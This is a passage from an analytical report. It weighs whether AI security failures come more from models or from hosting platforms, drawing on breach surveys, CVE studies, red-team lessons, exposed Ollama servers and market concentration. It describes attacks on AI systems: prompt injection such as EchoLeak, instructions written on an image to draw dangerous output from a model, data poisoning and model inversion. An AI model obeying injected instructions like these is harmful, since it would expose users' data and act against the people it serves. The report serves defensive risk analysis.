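| Model inversion | 24% | 19 | Model | Model |
| Model evasion (inputs designed to produce a wrong result) | 21% | 16 | Model | Model |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 | Model | Platform |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 | Model | Model |

Sorting by flaw puts 30 of the 107 percentage points (28%) under the platform and the rest (72%) under the model. Sorting by asset instead moves prompt injection to the platform, which raises the platform's share to 44%.

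The platform's share could rise much further. Model inversion takes skill, and publicly documented cases outside research are rare, so it is surprising that about 19 of these 78 organisations reported it. Some may have used the term for any chatbot answer that revealed confidential information, including text from a document the chatbot had just fetched through a connector. If all 19 did, the platform's share would be 66%. Counting every incident with missing access controls as a platform failure would raise it to 97%.

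Ponemon interviewed people familiar with each breach, but the interviewees classified their own organisations' incidents, and few companies have staff who could tell a poisoned model from a badly trained one. The answers from these 78 organisations therefore don't reliably show which layer fails more often.

IBM also asked where the affected AI came from. In 2025, 29% of the incidents involved AI that a vendor ran as an online service, 26% open-source AI, 26% models trained in-house, and 19% a vendor's AI installed on the customer's own computers. Judging which source is safest would also require knowing how many companies used each. For 2026, IBM reports similar incident rates for open-source and vendor AI.

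### Verizon's case records

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. It uses records of individual cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. Over 22,000 of the incidents were breaches, which Verizon defines as the confirmed disclosure of data to somebody unauthorised. An open database that nobody is known to have read would not count as a breach.

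Verizon's sample is far larger than IBM's and depends less on victims' own accounts. But Verizon sorts attackers' actions into seven broad categories, none of them specific to AI: malware, hacking, social attacks (tricking people), misuse by insiders, physical attacks, errors and environmental events. An analyst would probably have to file a prompt injection under hacking, along with SQL injection and stolen passwords. Verizon's main totals therefore can't show how many breaches depended on a model's behaviour.

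Attackers often succeed with methods that need no AI system. Excluding errors and misuse, 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, 16% with a fraudulent message and 13% with stolen credentials.

A third party, such as a supplier, was involved in 48% of all breaches, a share that had risen by 60% in a year. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Munera (2026) explains that Verizon distinguishes three kinds of third party: a company whose software the victim uses, one that stores the victim's data, and one with a connection to the victim's systems. The Drift theft involved two kinds, since Salesloft had the connection and Salesforce stored the data. A hosted AI service can be all three to the same customer.

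Verizon's 48% figure is good evidence that relying on other companies is risky, but weaker evidence against centralised AI platforms. Verizon's summary doesn't separate AI suppliers from other suppliers. The figure also includes attacks through flawed software that victims ran on their own computers, and a company that runs its own AI still has to get software from somebody.

Verizon also found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users had signed in with accounts their employer didn't control. Among the violations that companies' data-loss filters detected, employees most often submitted source code to AI services. These figures show how quickly hosted services are accumulating confidential material, often outside any retention agreement the employer has made, but they don't show that anyone has stolen it.

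### Recorded flaws

Researchers and software companies record many security flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In *SoK: Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues analysed 529 reported flaws in 75 widely used LLM software projects. They assigned 50.3% of the flaws to the application layer and 42.7% to the model layer.

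The split looks almost even only because their "model layer" consists of the software that developers use to train, store and run models. Without that software, the model's share of these flaws falls to almost nothing. A small change in definition has a larger effect here than in IBM's data.

The low figure would be just as misleading, because the catalogue was designed for software. An entry normally names a product, the affected versions and, ideally, a version that fixes the problem. This format suits a missing login check much better than a model's general tendency to follow instructions in an e-mail. When such a weakness is catalogued, the entry usually names the application around the model. For example, EchoLeak, which needed six failures in a row, is listed as a single flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

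The catalogue also misses many flaws in hosted services, because a provider can repair its own servers without telling anyone. Software that people run themselves may look worse than hosted software partly because its developers have to announce flaws so that users install the fixes.

Even a clear vulnerability can be disputed. Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many computers, let anyone who could reach it run code without logging in. Its developer, Anyscale, said this was not a flaw because Ray was meant for closed networks. The catalogue marked the entry as disputed, and many security scanners ignored it. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for months, stealing credentials and using the computers to mine cryptocurrency.

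### Bug bounties and security tests

Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws. HackerOne, which runs these reward programmes, reported in 2025 that valid reports of AI flaws had risen by 210% in a year, and reports of prompt injection by 540%. The number of programmes accepting reports about AI rose by 270% over the same period, so the number of valid AI reports per programme fell by about a sixth. Prompt injection reports per programme rose, though this may be because more people were looking for it.

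A penetration test is an attack that a company commissions on its own systems. Cobalt, which sells such tests, found in its *State of Pentesting Report 2025* that 32% of the flaws in LLM applications were serious, compared with 13% across all its tests. Customers had fixed 21% of the serious flaws in LLM applications, compared with 69% of serious flaws overall.

The repair rate could be low because many of the flaws were in a model that the customer had bought from somebody else and couldn't retrain, or because companies had rushed out new products and not yet had time to fix them. The repair rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Cobalt's customers also chose which systems to test, probably including many they were already worried about.

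Microsoft has an internal team that attacks the company's AI products before others can. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues drew on more than 80 of the team's operations. They advise testers to attack the whole system, because simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones and combining several weaknesses can work better than attacking the model alone.

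Two of their five case studies show why both layers need to be considered. In one, the team wrote instructions on an image and got a model that accepts pictures to produce dangerous content. In the other, an AI video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to Microsoft's internal systems. This second flaw would have been just as serious in an application without AI.

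Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that LLMs both amplify existing security risks and create new ones. They did not publish counts of flaws by layer. Such counts would have been hard to interpret anyway, because they depend partly on how much time a team spends testing the model and how much it spends testing the servers.

### What attackers bother to use

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined a related gap between research and practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Much academic research on attacking AI uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's result. Researchers can use gradients to find a nearly invisible change that makes an image classifier mistake one object for another. This usually requires either the model's weights or a great many queries to estimate the gradients.

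The team, which included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, compared this research with what attackers do. In one case study, they examined fraudulent web pages that had got past a detector trained to recognise imitations of well-known brands. The fraudsters had used simple techniques such as blurring, cropping or covering part of a logo, and appeared not to have needed gradient-based methods.

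Most of the systems Apruzzese and colleagues discussed were classifiers, and they wrote before companies had connected chatbots to their mail and files. Their argument still applies to LLMs in one respect, since a prompt injection requires only ordinary writing. But the fraudsters did fool a model, though with little effort, so the paper isn't evidence that attackers leave models alone or that nearly all the risk lies in the platform.

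MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, collects cases of attacks on AI in a public knowledge base called ATLAS. It labels some cases as incidents, including the attacks on Ray servers, and others as exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to show that they could. Counting the two together would make attacks on models look more common in practice than they are.

In another ATLAS incident, two people in China defeated a local tax system's face recognition by feeding prepared video to the login check in place of a live camera picture. They then issued false invoices and collected $77 million. The model accepted the video only because they could replace the phone's camera feed. MITRE chooses cases for what defenders can learn from them, so even the real incidents are not a representative sample.

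Verizon and Anthropic studied misuse of a hosted model more systematically, examining 793 malicious users of Claude whom Anthropic had caught between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Munera, Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk. Half of them sought help with about 15 or more attack techniques. Nearly all the techniques were already known from existing malware, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved rare ones.

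This suggests that such users mainly gain speed and convenience, and rarely seek help with attacks that few people could otherwise carry out. However, the study has two large gaps: it covers only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled are probably the hardest to catch; and it ended in February 2026. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the breach data are older still and predate the latest leading models.

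### Losses that never enter the counts

A company usually finds out about ransomware within hours because its computers stop working, but backdoors, stolen weights and stolen chats can go unnoticed. IBM's respondents attributed 15% of AI incidents to poisoning, but that figure leaves out any poisoning that nobody noticed and may include false alarms.

IBM excludes the largest breaches because a few enormous ones would distort its average. The breaches in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management. The number of people affected by the exposure at Chat & Ask AI was more than 200 times that upper limit. The study would probably also exclude a theft of model weights, because weights contain too few customer records, if any. The study can help a company plan for an ordinary breach, but it doesn't cover the losses that both sides in the dispute are worried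 about.

Surveys can't measure losses from a kind of disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose five leading AI developers have each operated for four years, giving 20 company-years, and none has lost its weights to hackers. If each company had a 14% chance of such a theft every year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.86^20). The record therefore fits any yearly risk from almost zero to about 14%, and the true risk could be higher if some thefts have gone unnoticed. If each theft cost $2 billion, a figure invented for illustration, a 14% risk would mean an expected loss of $280 million a year for each company, compared with $2 million at a risk of 0.1%.

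The same uncertainty applies to a bulk theft of stored chats from a leading provider, since no such theft is publicly known either.

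## Is one well-defended platform safer than many self-run systems?

A company that fears a large theft from a provider can download a model and run it on its own computers. Dragos advised customers with sensitive material to do this or buy directly from a leading provider. Running its own model takes the company's data out of the shared target, but the company must then defend that data itself. It still has no protection from flaws in the weights, which every copy shares, so the choice mainly affects risk in the platform layer.

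### The argument against shared systems

Security specialists had a similar dispute over Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance endangered everyone who depended on computers. By one estimate, Windows made up 94% of the "consumer client software" sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all computers therefore had the same flaws, and a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) could infect millions of them without being modified.

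Geer and colleagues called this a monoculture, the farming term for planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. They explained that spare computers help when a machine breaks down by chance, but not when the same attack works on the spares too. Using several kinds of computer limits such an attack. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a government or critical industry.

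The trade association that published the paper had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases. Dan Geer lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake after writing the paper, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). He spoke of "total vindication" after Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms. Everyone would still run Windows, but an attack that worked on one copy would be less likely to work on another.

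The comparison between Windows and a hosted AI service is imperfect. Windows users ran their own copies and often patched them late. The Slammer worm, for example, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. A hosted provider can install a fix once for all its customers. Geer and colleagues also accepted that a society with enough trained people can protect a unique and valuable target because it can see where to concentrate them, which supports relying on one guarded platform.

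### What a large provider can afford

Much of the cost of security is the same for one customer as for 1,000. Somebody has to watch the logs at night, test the software and install fixes. If 1,000 firms each have $5,000 a year to protect an AI system, each can buy a few days of a specialist's time. A provider that collects $5,000 from each of them has $5 million a year, enough for a team that works around the clock.

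Buyers seem to find this convincing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that data security was one of their reasons for preferring closed models to open ones. But their confidence isn't evidence that providers lose less data, and nobody has published comparable break-in rates for hosted and self-run systems.

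### An example with 1,000 firms

An example with invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on. Suppose 1,000 firms run their own systems, and each has a 2% chance of losing its data in a year, independently of the others. On average, 20 firms lose their data each year, and the number is almost always between 8 and 35.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use one platform with a 0.5% yearly chance of losing all their data. The expected loss falls to five firms' data a year, but on average the platform loses nothing in 199 years out of 200 and all 1,000 firms' data in the other.

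The expected loss also leaves out the extra harm that correlated losses can do. One way to include it is to raise the number of firms hit to the power of 1.5. Ten firms hit together then count as about 32, and 1,000 count as about 31,600.

The platform's expected harm is 0.005 × 1,000^1.5, or about 158. For the separate systems, a year with exactly 20 losses produces harm of 20^1.5, or about 89. Their expected harm is slightly higher, about 91, because a year with more losses than usual adds more harm than a year with fewer losses saves. The platform therefore loses a quarter as much data on average but does about 74% more expected harm.

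The two arrangements score the same when the power is about 1.36, but the right value probably differs between kinds of harm. For an outage, the power is likely to be above 1, because 1,000 customers looking for a substitute at once may overload it. For stolen data it could be below 1, because a gang with 1,000 firms' files may have time to exploit only a few dozen.

The platform's 0.5% yearly chance of a total loss may also rise as the platform grows. If one firm's data is worth $10,000 to a thief, no thief will spend $1 million to get it. With 1,000 firms' data in one place, the same attack could bring in $10 million, so the platform attracts attackers that none of the firms would have faced alone. If harm is measured by the number of firms that lose data, the platform is the better choice until its yearly chance of a total loss reaches 2%. If harm grows as the 1.5th power of that number,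 the chance has to stay below about 0.29%, which means the platform must be about seven times less likely to lose its data than an ordinary firm, while facing stronger attackers.

Dividing the same customers differently also changes the result:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a break-in | Expected number of firms hit | Expected harm (1.5th power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate systems | 2% each | 20 | 91 |
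| One platform | 0.5% | 5 | 158 |
| Two platforms with 500 firms each | 0.5% each | 5 | 112 |
| Ten platforms with 100 firms each | 0.5% each | 5 | 51 |
| One platform with ten sealed compartments, of which a break-in opens one | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 |

Geer and colleagues' suggested limit of one half would reduce the harm, but not to the level of the separate systems. Ten platforms would do better if each could afford equally good security. If each had a 1% chance of a break-in per year, the score would be about 104.

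Compartments help most in this example, but real ones are rarely fully separate because they usually share administrators, a login system and software updates. For instance, the attacker who broke into Drift's cloud account got tokens for hundreds of customers.

The score of 91 also depends on the separate systems failing independently. If all 1,000 firms run the same software, attackers may find one flaw that exposes many of them. Adding a 1% yearly chance that such a flaw exposes half the firms would raise the separate systems' expected harm to about 200, well above the platform's.

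### Exposed self-run servers

Many self-run systems share software, and many don't require a login. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used a search engine for internet-connected systems to look for 15 programs for running models or building applications on them. In April 2025 they found 320,102 services open to the internet. More than 40% used plain HTTP, which sends data unencrypted.

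This total overstates the problem. It includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and more than 118,000 web interfaces, most of which did not respond usefully to requests from strangers. Over 6,000 entries under one domain name shared two internet addresses, so there must be far fewer owners than services.

Hou and colleagues then tested a sample of servers for most of the programs by sending requests without a login. They got answers from 309 of 384 servers running Ollama, which makes it easy to run a model on one's own computer, but from only 10 of 362 running vLLM, which suits services with heavy traffic. If the samples were typical, about 125,000 Ollama servers and fewer than 200 vLLM servers were open to strangers. The Ollama figure may therefore not reflect the risk to a company with competent engineers.

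SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys later tracked Ollama servers for 293 days and counted 175,108, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Hou and colleagues say that Ollama is open to the internet by default, but SentinelLABS says that it normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If SentinelLABS is right, whoever set up most of these servers had changed that setting.

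Nearly half of the servers advertised models that could use tools. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious danger because a stranger might get such a model to read files or run code on the owner's network. But the advertisement shows only that the model can generate tool calls, not that the owner has connected any tools.

Ollama servers also have much in common. Nearly half used the same compressed format for their weights, and the most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. SentinelLABS calls this a monoculture, because one flaw in handling that format could affect a large share of the servers at once. Geer and colleagues' argument about Windows therefore applies at least as well to self-run models as to hosted ones.

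The Bleeding Llama flaw showed how this could happen. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) explains that the code Ollama used to load model files could let an outsider read parts of the server's memory with three requests and no login. The memory might contain API keys, standing instructions and other users' conversations. The security company Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May 2026 and estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet.

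Ollama had released a fix on 25 February, but it protected only the owners who installed it. Automatic updating could have helped, but NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn it off because Ollama's updater had unpatched flaws.

None of these counts gives a failure rate for self-run systems, because scans miss servers behind a firewall. Those servers are probably safer, and nobody knows how many exist. An open server also may not store old conversations, so a stranger who finds one may get little more than free use of the owner's hardware.

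### Years of warnings at OpenAI

A wealthy provider can afford good security but may not prioritise it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, draws on five people familiar with staff complaints that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some staff came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

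According to these people, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their work. It also kept research documents on Slack and GitHub. Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where it tests new models.

In 2023, after a hacker had entered OpenAI's messaging systems, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned its board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign spies, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI later fired him, and he and the company disagree about why.

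Events in 2026 made the warnings more credible. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room.

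OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It said that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate, restricted stores, and that the shared store doesn't contain the weights. One source said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduces a November post in which OpenAI announced another security drive and rewards of up to $172,000 for people who report serious flaws.

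Most of the complaints concern research secrets, so they provide little direct evidence of how well OpenAI guards customers' conversations. Unnamed sources may also have grievances against a company. But Hacktron's break-in supports their main point. In response, OpenAI thanked the researchers and took steps against similar attacks.

Anthropic had a break-in too. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said in late October that it had got into Anthropic's Slack channels. Anthropic said the data involved included some business contacts and basic user account records. OpenAI has since chosen Cathedral as a partner in its security drive.

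Competition may be a bigger obstacle to security than money for these companies. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. A hospital that runs its own model has a much smaller security budget, but it isn't competing to release new models. It can take a month to test a change before deploying it, which partly makes up for having fewer specialists.

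### Altered answers and lost service

Someone who controls a shared platform's instructions can change its answers for every user at once. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The fault was in the platform layer, since the model's weights were not changed.

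xAI didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Three months earlier it had blamed an employee for another unapproved change, which told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Users quickly noticed the May change to Grok's prompt because the answers were so out of place. A prompt that made Grok slightly more favourable to one company's products might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompts helps only if outsiders can confirm that the servers use the published version, for example through attestation.

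A company that runs its own model also writes its own system prompt, so no provider's employee can change it. Strangers may still be able to interfere if the server is open. Hou and colleagues found that 28% of the Ollama servers they tested responded to the command that deletes a model.

Several AI services can also fail together because they share a supplier. About a fifth of websites use Cloudflare to filter and speed up their traffic, and on 18 November 2025 much of its network stopped working. The cause was a change Cloudflare had made to a database's permissions, though it first suspected an attack. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise automated visitors, which pushed the file over a built-in limit and crashed the software.

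During the Cloudflare outage, many people couldn't reach services including ChatGPT, Claude and X. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and returned to normal in just under six. A customer who paid for Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, even though different companies make them. A model running on a computer in the customer's office would have kept working.

Most self-run systems are not fully isolated from one another. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues found, more than a quarter of the total, and Cloudflare hosted the second-largest number. A company that moves from a hosted model to its own server in Amazon's cloud no longer depends on the AI provider, but it still shares a possible point of failure with many others.

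### How concentrated is the market?

Three companies hold 88% of the business market for LLMs, according to a widely repeated estimate from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. In November 2025 the firm asked 495 decision-makers at American companies that use AI what share of their AI workloads used each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each application and checked them against published financial results where it could. It estimated the shares at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

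The 88% is therefore an estimated share of what American companies spend on models through APIs. It doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT at home, or companies in other countries. Earlier that year, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the same three companies' shares at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% together.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, gives a very different ranking, with OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. Each investor found that a company it had invested in was ahead. Different samples may explain part of the gap between the rankings, but neither deserves much trust.

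The surveys agree much more closely on the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Decoder, a16z's respondents expected OpenAI to have 53% of spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, a total of 89%. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) reports a lower figure for the three, about 76% of usage across more than 20,000 organisations that monitor their AI applications with Langfuse's software. The three companies probably supply between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the models that businesses use, at least among the kinds of customer these sources cover.

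These shares don't show who holds the customers' data. Businesses can use OpenAI's models directly or through a cloud company, and the cloud company may store the logs. So the developer's market share is a better guide to how far a flaw in a model could spread than to how many conversations one break-in could expose.

Companies are using models from more developers. In a16z's survey, 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Using several providers helps when one service stops working, but it can make a leak more likely. If a company sends the same documents to three providers, each with an independent 0.5% yearly chance of leaking them, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 1.5%.

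### What financial authorities say

Financial authorities are especially concerned about shared suppliers because trouble at several banks can spread to others. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, published a report on AI in November 2024. According to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*, the FSB put dependence on outside suppliers, and the small number of them, first among the AI weaknesses that could threaten the whole system. A month earlier, the International Monetary Fund had warned about relying on a few outside AI providers in its *Global Financial Stability Report*.

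The FSB listed market correlations as a separate danger. If many banks use similar models to judge loans or investments, they may all make the same mistake or sell at the same time. Running the models on their own servers wouldn't prevent this, because the models would still be similar.

By August 2026 the FSB was more worried about attacks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system. He warned that dependence on a few technology providers could undermine confidence across the market, the Straits Times reported in *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. He urged financial institutions and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate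 concern’*).

The European Central Bank reached a similar conclusion in research it published on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that banks and asset managers can face the same risks if they rely on the same technology, even when they use AI for different tasks, such as detecting fraud and managing investments. A fraud team at one bank and an investment team at another might not realise they share a supplier.

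These are warnings about what could happen, and the authorities don't yet have the information to estimate how likely it is. In October 2025 the FSB found that the authorities' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. They lacked data and had no standard categories for describing how banks use AI, so a regulator would struggle to work out how many banks would be in trouble if one AI provider failed.
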